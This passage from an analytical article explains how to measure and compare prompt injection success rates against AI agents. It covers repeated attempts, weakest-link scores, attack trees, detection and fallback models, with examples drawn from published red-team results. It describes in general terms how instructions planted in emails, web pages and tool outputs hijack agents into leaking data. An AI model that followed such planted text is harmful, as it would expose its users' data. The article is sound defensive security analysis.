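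Comparisons within the September results are safer. Fable 5.1 (1.0%), Opus 5 (4.8%) and Fable 5 (6.5%) faced the same attacks under the same policy on fallbacks. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Comparisons with these models are less exact because Gray Swan tested them through their developers' public services, which may include extra safeguards. Qwen 3.8's results also exclude computer use, and excluding it would have cut Fable 5.1's average from 1.0% to 0.3% or less.

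### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for comparing success rates. Its examples are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to produce material it should refuse, but the argument is meant to apply more widely.

They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a clinical trial estimates how a drug would work in a wider population. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which goals attackers have and how common each goal is, and what attackers know and can do. The tester must also say how the results of repeated attempts combine. Two rates are then comparable if they meet two conditions:

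- Conceptual coherence: a comparison of the underlying probabilities would support the conclusion that someone wants to draw.
- Measurement validity: each test measures its own probability accurately.

Using Opus 5's two scores to argue that the model became less secure fails the first condition, because the mix of goals and the test conditions both changed between July and September.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a more serious flaw in a study that compared two jailbreak methods and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The study generated 392 responses per goal with the first method and scored the most promising one, but generated only one response per goal with the second. If each response had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year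 survival on another.

Measurement can fail because the test includes the wrong tasks. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps, for example, and a model that provides them has not done anything dangerous. Measurement can also fail because the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, makes mistakes:

Measured rate = T × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)

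Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, while the corresponding figures for the second are 90% and 30%. They recommend that testers report the judge's errors separately for each system.

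False alarms matter most when the true rate is low, as it is for many current agents. Suppose attacks succeed 0.5% of the time, and the judge counts every success correctly but also counts one in 200 failed attacks as a success. The measured rate is then about 1.0%, twice the true rate. Gray Swan's competition was partly protected against this because in 39 of its 41 scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

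### Adding a well-defended vector

An average can fall when the attacker gains an option. The support agent in the earlier six-leaf example had four ways in, with success rates of 5%, 2%, 1% and 3%. Suppose the owner connects new tools, and instructions planted in the output of each one hijack the model 0.5% of the time. If the vectors succeed or fail independently, the results are:

| Ways in | Average | Union probability |
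|---|---|---|
| The original four | 2.75% | 10.6% |
| One more at 0.5% | 2.30% | 11.0% |
| Ten more at 0.5% | 1.14% | 15.0% |

Adding an attack vector lowers the average success rate if the new vector's rate is below the existing average. But it raises the probability that at least one vector succeeds whenever its rate is above zero, because it sometimes works when all the others have failed.

Removing a vector can raise the average success rate while lowering the system's risk. If the owner disconnects the tool behind the 1% vector, the average rises from 2.75% to 3.33% but the union probability falls from 10.6% to 9.7%, so someone who judged the change by the average would reconnect the tool.

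This problem appears in a published risk formula. Jamshidi (2026), in *SGTO-MAS*, describes a system that chooses which agents from a pool of 20 should work on a query. It defines the risk of prompt injection as the average over the chosen agents:

Injection risk = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_K) / K

K is the number of agents chosen, and each P is the probability that a given agent follows the planted instructions. If the system starts with one agent at 8% and adds three at 2%, the average falls from 8% to 3.5%. An attacker who can reach all four agents would hijack at least one 13.4% of the time, if the attempts succeed or fail independently.

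The average would be correct if the planted text reached one agent, chosen at random. Jamshidi's system also compares the agents' answers before it produces a final one, which might filter out the answer of a single hijacked agent. But this comparison cannot undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a file to a stranger. Jamshidi's threat model adds up the agents' risks for tool misuse, so every extra agent increases the total. But it averages their risks for data leaks, even though one leaking agent is enough to expose the data.

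Other parts of the design work against this flaw. The system caps the agents' total exposure to threats and applies a penalty for each agent it adds. In the experiments, it chose about four agents on average. Still, the reported risk scores do not behave like the chance that an attacker hijacks at least one agent. That chance could not be lower with all 20 agents than with only some of them, yet using all 20 scored 0.389, while a random selection scored 0.498. The scores combine several kinds of risk, so they do not test the injection formula directly.

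### Where an average is the right number

Because accidents aren't aimed at an agent's weakest point, an owner can predict how many will happen by multiplying the number of tasks of each kind by the failure rate for that kind and adding up the results. Dividing that sum by the total number of tasks gives a weighted average failure rate.

The same calculation suits untargeted attacks, such as Anthropic's example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. The weights have to match what the agent encounters. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 planted instructions in a year, 900 in emails and 100 on web pages, with success rates of 0.5% and 4%. The expected number of successes is 4.5 from emails and 4 from web pages, for a total of 8.5, or 0.85%. An unweighted average of the two rates, 2.25%, would give 22.5. If the attackers learn that web pages work better and move all 1,000 instructions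 there, the old weights no longer apply and the expected number rises to 40.

An average is also less noisy than a maximum because it draws on every trial, whereas the highest measured rate depends on a single vector, often one where more attacks than usual succeeded by chance. Suppose an agent has ten vectors, each with a true success rate of 2%, and the owner runs 50 trials on each. The average over all 500 trials will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true rate. The highest of the ten measured rates will be at least 4%, double the true rate, in about 95% of such tests, and at least 6% in over half of them.

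When attacks rarely succeed, their success rates are hard to compare even after thousands of trials. In the computer use test with Shade, attacks succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5 with reasoning on, and Anthropic considers the difference indistinguishable from noise. An owner who needs the success rate for the worst vector can identify that vector in a first round of tests, then estimate its rate using only new trials.

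## How much does it matter that an attacker can try again?

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent and equally likely to work. The real chance is usually lower, because the 1% is an average across test scenarios, some of which are easy to attack and others nearly impossible. A system owner who knows only the average can therefore badly misjudge what a persistent attacker could achieve.

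### The formula for repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and k the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the union probability again, with k tries at one vector in place of one try at each of several vectors.

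| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then levels off. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the attacker reaches an even chance after about 0.7/p attempts, which is 7 attempts at 10%, 69 at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. A defence that cuts the success rate to a tenth therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. Whether that is enough depends on how much money or effort each attempt takes.

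### Why the average rate overstates the result

Suppose a test has two scenarios. Attacks succeed 20% of the time in the first and never in the second, so the average success rate is 10%. The last two columns compare the correct average with the result of putting 10% into the formula.

| Attempts in each scenario | First scenario | Second scenario | Correct average | Formula with p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
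| 1 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0% | 44.6% | 65.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0% | 50.0% | over 99.9% |

After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the first scenario and still has no chance in the second.

The error always goes in this direction. Write f(p) for 1 − (1 − p)^k. The slope of this curve is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which falls as p rises whenever the attacker has at least two attempts. A curve with a falling slope is concave, meaning that a straight line joining any two of its points lies below it. For scenarios with success rates a and b, the correct average is the midpoint of such a line, and the formula gives the point on the curve directly above:

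[f(a) + f(b)] / 2 ≤ f((a + b) / 2)

The two sides are equal only if a = b or the attacker has a single attempt. With two attempts, the gap is ((a − b) / 2)², so it depends only on the difference between a and b. The inequality holds for any number of scenarios, by Jensen's inequality.

A tester can avoid the error by calculating the result for each scenario first and averaging afterwards. Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026), in *DUMA-Bench*, do this from the defender's side. Their benchmark tests agents that work with simulated users, and one of its measures is the chance that an agent stays safe in all of k runs of a task. If the agent stayed safe in s of n runs, the estimate is:

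C(s, k) / C(n, k)

The estimated chance that all k attempts fail is C(s, k), the number of ways to choose k of the safe runs, divided by C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k of all the runs. If an agent stayed safe in four of five runs, the estimate for two attempts is 6/10, so an attacker who tries twice has an estimated 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Aleksandrov and colleagues average these estimates over the tasks. The method needs at least k runs of every task, so their five runs per task are too few to estimate an attacker's success rate over 200 attempts.

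### How Anthropic counts successes

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives two rates for coding, computer use and browsing. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

The coding and computer use results come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trains it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Shade has therefore practised on the exact tasks in the test, but it does not keep learning from the model it is now attacking. (Anthropic also reports results for a newer and much stronger version, which succeeded in nearly every coding scenario.)

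For browsing, Anthropic used attacks that professional testers had developed against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. There were 110 scenarios, with 10 attempts in each. The scenarios ensured that the agent encountered the planted instructions, and a program checked whether the attack worked.

### Testing the formula

This table compares the formula's results for Fable 5.1's attempt-level rates with the scenario-level results. All rates are without prompt injection probes.

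| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Attempt-level rate | Scenarios predicted by the formula | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 26 of 110 (23%) | 10 of 110 (9%) |
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% | 40 of 40 (100%) | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 (13%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

In browsing, the formula overstates the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeds by a factor of about 2.6. All 29 successful attempts came from 10 scenarios, where attacks worked 29% of the time on average. All 1,000 attempts in the other 100 scenarios failed.

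The coding result rules out equal difficulty across scenarios even more firmly. Nine scenarios survived 200 attempts, but if attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time in every scenario, the chance of a given scenario surviving that many would be less than one in 200 million.

Computer use had only two successes, too few to test the formula, although they appear to confirm it. The five successful attacks on Opus 5 with reasoning on are more informative, because all five came in one scenario. If the scenarios were equally difficult, we would expect five successes to be spread across about four of them, and the chance of all five landing in one would be about one in 40,000.

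The difficulty is uneven partly because different models answered different requests. In 11% of the browsing attempts, a safety classifier had switched the session to Opus 4.8, and these attempts account for 20 of the 29 successes. About 17% of these attempts succeeded, compared with less than 1% of those that Fable 5.1 handled alone. If some scenarios regularly set off the classifier and others never do, the first group will be much easier to attack.

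The two kinds of rate can also give different impressions of the same models. In coding, the attempt-level rate was 9.26% for Fable 5.1 and 2.68% for Opus 5 with reasoning on, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. But attacks succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and 27 against Opus 5. Opus 5 is much the safer of the two against a single attempt and only slightly safer against 200. (Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its own system card.)

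Scenario-level rates are comparable only when the number of attempts is the same. The 9% for browsing and the 78% for coding do not show how much safer browsing is, because the attacker had 20 times as many attempts per scenario in coding. A scenario may also be unsafe even if every attempt failed. An attack that works 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one test in 20. An attack that works 1.5% of the time would fail 200 times in a row about as often. That rate is low for a single attempt, but an attacker with a thousand attempts would probably succeed at least once.

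If a developer publishes only an attempt-level rate, an owner can still work out a range for the scenario-level rate. It can't be lower than the attempt-level rate, and on average it won't be higher than the rate the formula gives. For browsing, the range is 2.6% to 23%, which contains the measured 9%. For coding, it is 9% to 100%, which is too wide to be very useful.

### The curves for older models

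Results for two older models show how the formula's error grows with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards had a success rate of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker's overall chance would have passed 78.6% after eight attempts and reached near certainty long before the 200th.

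The 78.6% figure matches 11 out of 14, and the later computer use test has 14 scenarios. The figure is therefore probably the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, with all 200 failing in the other three. If so, it would be wrong to tell the owner of a particular agent that a persistent attacker has a 78.6% chance of success, because the chance depends on the agent. The attacker would almost certainly succeed against some agents and might need many more attempts against a few others.

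The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% after 100, which is far too high.

The published figures fit much better if we assume that some cases are harder than others. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in 63% of cases and never succeeds in the rest. The results would then be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, all close to the published figures. Three data points cannot prove that the cases divide so neatly, and attacks would presumably succeed eventually in some of the "never" cases. But the calculation shows that the success rate can level off far below 100% without the model getting better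 at resisting later attempts.

Measured attack success rates can fall below the formula's predictions after only ten attempts. On the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reports attack success rates for Fable 5 of 0.6% with one attempt, 4.9% with ten and 6.5% with 15. Starting from 0.6%, the formula gives 5.8% for ten attempts and 8.6% for 15.

Many developers don't publish how attack success rates change with repeated attempts. In its February comparison, VentureBeat found this information missing from both OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 and Google's model card for Gemini 3.

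### What counts as an attempt

The same k can describe three different activities:

- **A retry** puts the same text in front of the same agent again. If an agent checks a web page every morning, instructions planted on that page get a new attempt each day at no extra cost. The result can change because a model's output varies from run to run.
- **A new text** is a different attack on the same agent. It can succeed where the first text had no chance, especially if the attacker can see why the first one failed.
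- **A new victim** is another agent that reads the same text. If both agents run the same model with similar tools, a text that is useless against one is probably useless against the other.

A tester should state which of these a rate refers to. Gray Swan's benchmark seems to combine the first two, since it ran each of its 1,804 attacks about four times against Fable 5.1 but reports results for up to 15 attempts.

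The turns in a long conversation are steps in one attack, because each message builds on the model's earlier answers, so the formula does not apply to them. VentureBeat cites a test by the security firm Promptfoo in which the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns.

An attacker who learns from each failure also breaks the assumption of a constant p, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. The chance of success can then rise faster than the formula implies, which counteracts the effect of uneven difficulty. An owner therefore can't treat the formula's answer as an upper limit on this attacker's chance of success.

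### Detection and lockout

Attackers outside a laboratory rarely get 200 attempts without consequences. Anthropic calls its Shade tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system and risk detection more with every attempt.

A simple model shows how much detection can matter. Suppose that the owner notices each failed attempt with probability d and then locks the attacker out for good, and that the attacker otherwise keeps trying until something works. In each round, the attacker succeeds with probability p, is locked out with probability (1 − p)d, or goes on to the next round. The chance of eventual success is:

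p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With a success rate of 1% per attempt, the results are:

| Share of failed attempts that the owner notices | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

An attacker with a 1% success rate per message is certain to get in eventually if they can keep trying without limit. If the owner notices one failure in ten and blocks the attacker the first time they notice one, the attacker's chance falls to 9%. If the owner instead blocks the sender after five suspicious messages, the chance is 4.9%.

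Both calculations assume that a lockout works. An attacker who can open another email account for free gets a new set of attempts, so the owner would have to detect the pattern across senders. An attacker can also subscribe to the same product, try hundreds of texts on their own account and send only the best one to the target, whose owner sees a single attempt. The browsing test shows that attacks can carry over, since some that the testers developed on Opus 4.7 still worked against later models.

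### Which rate belongs on the leaf

The right value for a leaf depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether all the attempts have the same target. The last column of this table uses Fable 5.1's browsing results without probes, on the assumption that they also hold for an agent that reads email.

| Attacker | What the owner wants to know | Value to use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a single chance | Will this attempt work? | Attempt-level rate | 2.6% |
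| Sends a mass mailing | How many agents will follow the instructions? | Attempt-level rate × number of recipients | About 26 in 1,000 |
| Targets one agent patiently | Will any attempt work against this agent? | Scenario-level rate for a realistic number of attempts | 9% with ten attempts |

For an attacker with a single chance, the attempt-level rate is a suitable estimate only if the attacker could not practise beforehand. If the attacker has practised on a similar agent, the success rate of the best attack text is a better estimate than the average over all texts.

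Uneven difficulty changes how victims are spread across mass mailings, but not the expected number per mailing. Suppose that one text in ten works against 26.4% of agents and the other nine never work. The average rate is still 2.64%, and a mailing of one text to 1,000 agents still produces about 26 victims on average. But nine in ten such mailings would have no victims, and one in ten would have about 264. The repeated-attempt formula would put the chance of at least one victim near 100%, when it is actually about 10%.

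The best estimate of a patient attacker's chance of success comes from tests on scenarios that resemble the owner's agent. The owner of a support agent that never touches code learns little from the fact that attacks succeeded in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. If the attacker could make only 20 attempts, the result after 200 is too high. To calculate the result after 20, the owner needs the number of successes in each scenario, but Anthropic's tables give only the totals.

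When an attack has several steps, the owner should apply the formula for repeated attempts to the whole attack, not to each leaf. In the earlier six-leaf example, the best single path (5% for the email, then 50% for the message) succeeds 2.5% of the time, so at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 22% of the time. Applying the formula to each leaf would give 40% for the hijack and 99.9% for sending the data, or 40% overall. That is nearly twice the correct figure, because this method counts ten chances to send the data even if only one of the ten emails hijacked the model.

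## Is an agent only as secure as its weakest link?

An attacker with several ways into an agent can choose which one to use for each attempt. In the earlier six-leaf example, planted instructions hijack a support agent 5% of the time when placed in an email, 3% in a shared document, 2% on a web page and 1% in a tool's output. An attacker who knows these rates and has only one attempt will send an email. Even if the owner made the other three ways in completely safe, this attacker would still succeed 5% of the time.

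This is the argument for the weakest-link score, which is the success rate of the attacker's easiest path. Repairing that path lowers the score only until another path becomes the easiest. If the owner cuts the email's success rate from 5% to 1%, the score falls only to 3%, because the attacker switches to the shared document.

The argument assumes that the attacker knows which path is easiest, can use any of them, tries only one, and would cause the same harm through each. An attacker who lacks that knowledge or access does worse than the score, and one who tries several paths can do better. If some paths lead to more harm than others, the easiest may not matter most.

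### Attackers who lack knowledge or access

An attacker who knows nothing about the agent might pick one of the four entry points at random and would succeed 2.75% of the time, the average of their success rates. An attacker who recognises the best entry point half the time, and otherwise picks at random, would succeed 3.9% of the time. The weakest-link score is therefore an upper limit on the success rate of a single attempt, and an attacker with partial knowledge gets closer to it.

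Planning for the upper limit is still sensible, because the attacker's ignorance can end without warning, for example when a former employee describes the system to someone else.

Access restricts an attacker's choice of entry point more firmly. Suppose that instructions in a shared document work 8% of the time instead of 3%, but only employees can edit the documents. The weakest-link score is then 8% for a dishonest employee and 5% for an outsider, whose best option is email. An outsider could first steal an employee's login, but if that works 10% of the time, the whole path succeeds only 0.8% of the time. The owner needs a separate score for each kind of attacker, because a single score of 8% would overstate the danger from outsiders and might draw attention away from email.

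### Attackers who try several paths

When an attacker tries every vector once, the chance of at least one success lies between two limits:

max(p₁, p₂, …) ≤ union probability ≤ p₁ + p₂ + …

The union probability, the chance that at least one vector works, is at least the weakest-link score, because trying more vectors cannot undo a success on the best one. It is at most the sum of the vectors' success rates, which counts a case twice if two vectors both work in it. Both limits hold even if the vectors are not independent. The union probability equals the weakest-link score if the other vectors work only in cases where the best one also works, and it equals the sum if no two vectors work in the same case.

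The chance that an attack succeeds through at least one of the support agent's four entry points is between 5% and 11%, or 10.6% if the entry points are independent. The weakest-link score is 5%, less than half of the independent estimate.

Sometimes the limits are so close that an owner needs only the score. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. If those rates held for an agent with all three surfaces, an attacker with 15 attempts on each would succeed between 4.1% and about 4.4% of the time. By contrast, attacks through the three routes that Zhang and colleagues tested against Kimi-K2.5 succeeded 53%, 37% and 31% of the time. These rates add up to more than 100%, so the limits show only that the chance of at least one attack succeeding is 53% or higher.

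The score is most misleading when an agent has many vectors with similar rates. Here is a comparison of two invented systems:

| System | Weakest-link score | Union probability if independent | Sum of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten vectors at 5% each | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| One vector at 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first system is four times as safe by the weakest-link score, but an attacker who tries every vector once is twice as likely to break into it as into the second. The ranking changes when the attacker tries a fifth vector, because the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises from 18.5% with four vectors at 5% each to 22.6% with five.

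An early team of reliability engineers made a similar mistake when they assumed first that a machine would be as reliable as its weakest part, and later that it would be as reliable as its average part. If a machine needs 100 parts that each work 99% of the time and fail independently, all of them work together only 37% of the time, while both rules would give 99%.

The comparison in the table favours the one-vector system because the attacker gets only one attempt against it, but ten against the other system. If the attacker could also make ten independent attempts on the 20% vector, at least one would succeed 89% of the time, and the weakest-link ranking would be correct. In general, an attacker with a fixed number of attempts does best to use them all on the easiest vector, provided that the chance of success there stays the same with each attempt.

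Repeated attempts often don't work that way, as the browsing tests of Fable 5.1 showed. If "20%" means that the vector works against one agent in five, repeating a failed attack on the same agent achieves little, but a different vector might still work, so the table's comparison is fair. The owner therefore has to know whether a vector's failures come from chance or from a lasting property of the agent.

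### Paths that do different amounts of harm

The easiest path may not be the most damaging. Suppose planted instructions in an email work 5% of the time but expose only one customer's order history, at a cost of $200. Instructions on a web page work 1% of the time but expose the whole database, at a cost of $100,000. The expected loss per attempt is $10 by email and $1,000 through the web page. An owner who secured the email entry point because it had the higher success rate would remove about 1% of the combined expected loss.

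Attackers choose entry points by what they hope to gain. A thief who wants the database will use the web page despite its lower success rate, while a prankster may be satisfied with any success. This is another reason to calculate the score separately for each attacker.

If the attacker tries every path and the losses add up, the expected loss is:

p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

h is the harm done by each path. The formula holds whether or not the paths are independent, but it overstates the loss if two paths expose the same records, because the second theft adds little harm. In that case, the owner should multiply the probability that at least one path succeeds by the harm of a single theft.

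Anthropic's tests give a reason to check how severe successful attacks are, as well as how frequent. Without safeguards, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of browsing attempts and 0.07% of computer-use attempts, so browsing looks like the weak link for an agent that does both. But Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. Before deciding which surface to repair first, the agent's owner would also need to know what the two successful computer-use attacks could have done.

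MATRA avoids part of this problem by giving each harmful outcome its own tree, so every path in a tree leads to the same kind of harm. The scale of that harm can still differ between paths. A web address in a chatbot's reply might carry a few customer records, while an email attachment could carry thousands.

### Measuring the weakest link

An owner rarely knows the true success rates and has to estimate them from tests. The highest of several estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is right on average.

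The highest measured success rate in a round of tests overestimates, on average, the true rate of the worst vector, which is the one with the highest true rate. The worst vector's measured rate is correct on average. The highest measured rate is never lower than that measured rate, and it is sometimes higher because another vector had a lucky run of successes.

If two vectors each succeed 10% of the time and each is tested ten times, the higher of the two measured rates averages 15%. With 1,000 trials on each, it averages about 10.5%. The bias shrinks with more trials and grows with more vectors. In the earlier example of ten vectors, each with a true rate of 2% and 50 trials, the highest measured rate averages 5.4%, while the measured rate for a single such vector would average the correct 2%.

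This makes it unfair to compare two agents by their highest measured rates when testers examined different numbers of entry points. A developer who publishes results for ten entry points will tend to report a worse maximum than one who publishes results for two, even if their agents are equally robust.

Incomplete testing biases the estimate downward, because the highest measured rate covers only the vectors and attacks that testers tried, and a real attacker may know a better one. New trials on the apparent worst vector remove the upward bias that comes from picking the highest of several noisy rates, but they don't account for untested attacks.

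### Two meanings of "weakest link"

A chain fails if any link breaks. A system's defences fail the same way when the attacker has alternatives, because one undefended way in is enough. An attack tree represents these alternatives with an OR node, and the weakest link is the easiest path under it.

People also describe an attack as a chain of steps that the attacker has to complete in order. EchoLeak needed five steps, and Microsoft could have stopped it at any of them. For the attacker, the weakest link is the hardest step, because under an AND node the chance of completing all the steps can't be higher than the chance of completing that one.

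Van hamme and colleagues use "weakest link" for the lowest likelihood across an attacker's objectives and "weakest-link risk" for the risk from the single easiest path. The max-min rule combines the two, but advice to "fix the weakest link" could refer to either.

For example, suppose an attacker has two ways into a system, which succeed 60% and 20% of the time, and two ways to get data out, which succeed 10% and 2% of the time. One adviser might call the 60% way in the weakest link because it is the attacker's easiest step. Another might use the term for getting the data out, because the attack is most likely to fail there. The attacker's best path combines the 60% way in with the 10% way out and succeeds 6% of the time. Closing that way in lowers this to 2%, and closing that way out lowers it to 1.2%. The owner can choose between the two repairs by comparing these results with the cost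 of each.

The two senses also explain why max-min can understate or overstate the chance of success for an attacker who tries everything. At an OR node, it takes the lowest possible value of the union probability, which understates the attacker's chance. At an AND node, it takes the highest possible value of the joint probability, which overstates it. The shape of the tree determines which error is larger.

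Van hamme and colleagues recommend assessing the full attack surface, meaning the total exposure across all feasible vectors, as well as the easiest path. This second view is meant to reveal cases where several comparable paths create a serious risk although none stands out. In their customer-data tree, blocking web requests from the shell did not change the weakest-link risk, but the full-surface view would show that the attacker had lost one of four ways to get the data out. This is progress if the owner plans to close the others as well.

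MATRA also acknowledges that its max-min rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. It attaches no percentages to its grades, but suppose "Moderate" means a 10% chance of success. An attacker who tried six independent vectors at that rate would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. Max-min would still rate the likelihood Moderate, which gives a risk of 6 if the impact is High. If the system's owner considered 47% a High likelihood, the risk would be 9.

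Paths can also interact more directly, as when a poisoned memory makes the next attack easier. Counting vectors would miss this because the second vector's success rate depends on what happened on the first. Van hamme and colleagues say the full-surface view only partly solves the problem, and they leave a formal method for combining uncertain paths to future work.

### Who makes the repairs

In a large company, different teams may look after an agent's email connection, browser and document access. How their work combines affects how much each team is willing to do. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian treats reliability as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. People may then leave the work to others, making the system less reliable than it should be.

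Varian distinguishes three cases, which correspond roughly to the rules for combining the values on an attack tree:

| Varian's case | Reliability depends on | Closest situation in an attack tree |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The lowest effort | Alternatives, with an attacker who takes the easiest |
| Best shot | The highest effort | Joint requirements, if only the hardest step counts |
| Total effort | The sum of the efforts | Alternatives with low rates, with an attacker who tries them all |

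In the weakest-link case, a team gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful team. If the browser team has done little, extra work by the email team will not stop an attacker who can use the browser. Each team therefore has a reason to do no more than the least careful one. A company could respond by setting a standard that every team must meet, or by helping the team furthest behind.

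Best shot applies when an attacker has to get past several barriers and the strongest one decides the outcome. For example, if one team builds a network allow-list that stops every theft, a second team's detector for planted instructions adds no protection against theft. Each team may wait for another to build the strong barrier, so the company should make one team responsible for it. MATRA refers to a weakest link across objectives, but this is closer to best shot because an attacker's hardest step is the defender's strongest barrier.

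Best shot is only an approximation when every barrier lets some attacks through, because a weaker barrier can still stop some of the attacks that get past the strongest one.

Total effort fits an attacker who tries every vector, because the union probability is close to the sum of the rates when they are low. Suppose the owner of the support agent can lower one of its success rates by two percentage points:

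| Repair | Weakest-link score | Union probability if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10.6% |
| Email, from 5% to 3% | 3% | 8.7% |
| Shared document, from 3% to 1% | 5% | 8.8% |

Repairing the shared document does not improve the weakest-link score. Against an attacker who tries every entry point, however, it reduces risk almost as much as repairing the email, so the owner should make whichever repair is cheaper. The choice between these rules can therefore affect which team gets funding.

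### The fallback model

An agent's weak link may also be the model that answers a request. In the older of Anthropic's two coding tests of Fable 5.1 with Shade, 95% of the valid responses came from Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model for requests that appear to concern hacking. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

Only one model answers each request, so the two models' contributions add up without any double counting:

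95% × 9.77% + 5% × 0% = 9.3%

This is very close to the overall rate of 9.26%. The test also illustrates the weakest-link argument. Making Fable 5.1 more resistant could not have reduced the number of successful attacks, because none of them succeeded against Fable 5.1. A more robust fallback model or a classifier that rerouted fewer requests might have reduced it.

The newer, stronger version of Shade produced the same pattern. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered about 64% of the requests and accounted for all the successful attacks. The overall success rate was 56.87%, so nearly nine in ten attacks on Opus 4.8 must have succeeded. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a success. If each request were an independent trial, zero successes in 369 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.8%, and zero in 2,826 with up to about 0.1%.

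These results do not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that reached Opus 4.8. The classifier may have rerouted the most effective attacks to Opus 4.8, the fallback model, and left Fable 5.1 with the weaker ones.

The figures for Opus 5 suggest that the choice of requests matters. In the older coding test, 57% of the valid responses to requests sent to Opus 5 also came from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, yet the overall attack success rate was only 2.68% with reasoning on. Even if every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, attacks on it would have succeeded only about 4.7% of the time, about half the 9.77% in the test of Fable 5.1. Both tests used the same fallback model, so the difference presumably comes from the requests that reached it.

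In Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against both models. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered in 1,653 of the runs that tested Fable 5.1, and one attack succeeded (0.06%). Fable 5.1 answered in the other 5,471, and four succeeded (0.07%). Five successes are too few to rule out a small difference, but the results do rule out one as large as in the coding test. At that test's rate of 9.77%, about 160 attacks on Opus 4.8 would have succeeded.

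One possible explanation is where the attacks came from. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models, so its attacks may be better suited to Opus 4.8 than to Fable 5.1. The browser attacks came from tests against Opus 4.7, and most of them also worked against Opus 4.8. Gray Swan chose the benchmark's attacks because they worked on many models, so they would have less of an advantage against any particular one.

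To find out, a tester could send the same attacks to both models, or randomly choose which model answers. Outside testers cannot easily do this with Fable 5.1, because Anthropic now requires them to leave its blocking classifiers on.

An owner also needs to know how often the fallback model will answer. Anthropic reported when it introduced Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, that under 5% of sessions triggered the fallback on average. In the older coding test, however, the fallback model supplied 99% of Fable 5's valid responses. Multiplying 9.77% by 5% gives about 0.5%, but this is a fair estimate only if sessions under attack fall back as rarely as ordinary ones. Attacked sessions may fall back much more often, since planted instructions can resemble hacking. If attackers can influence which model answers, 9.77% is the safer figure to plan with. An owner who can run tests should record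 which model answered each request and use the fallback model's share of answers in the attacked sessions.

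## What if the vectors, or the defences, are not independent?

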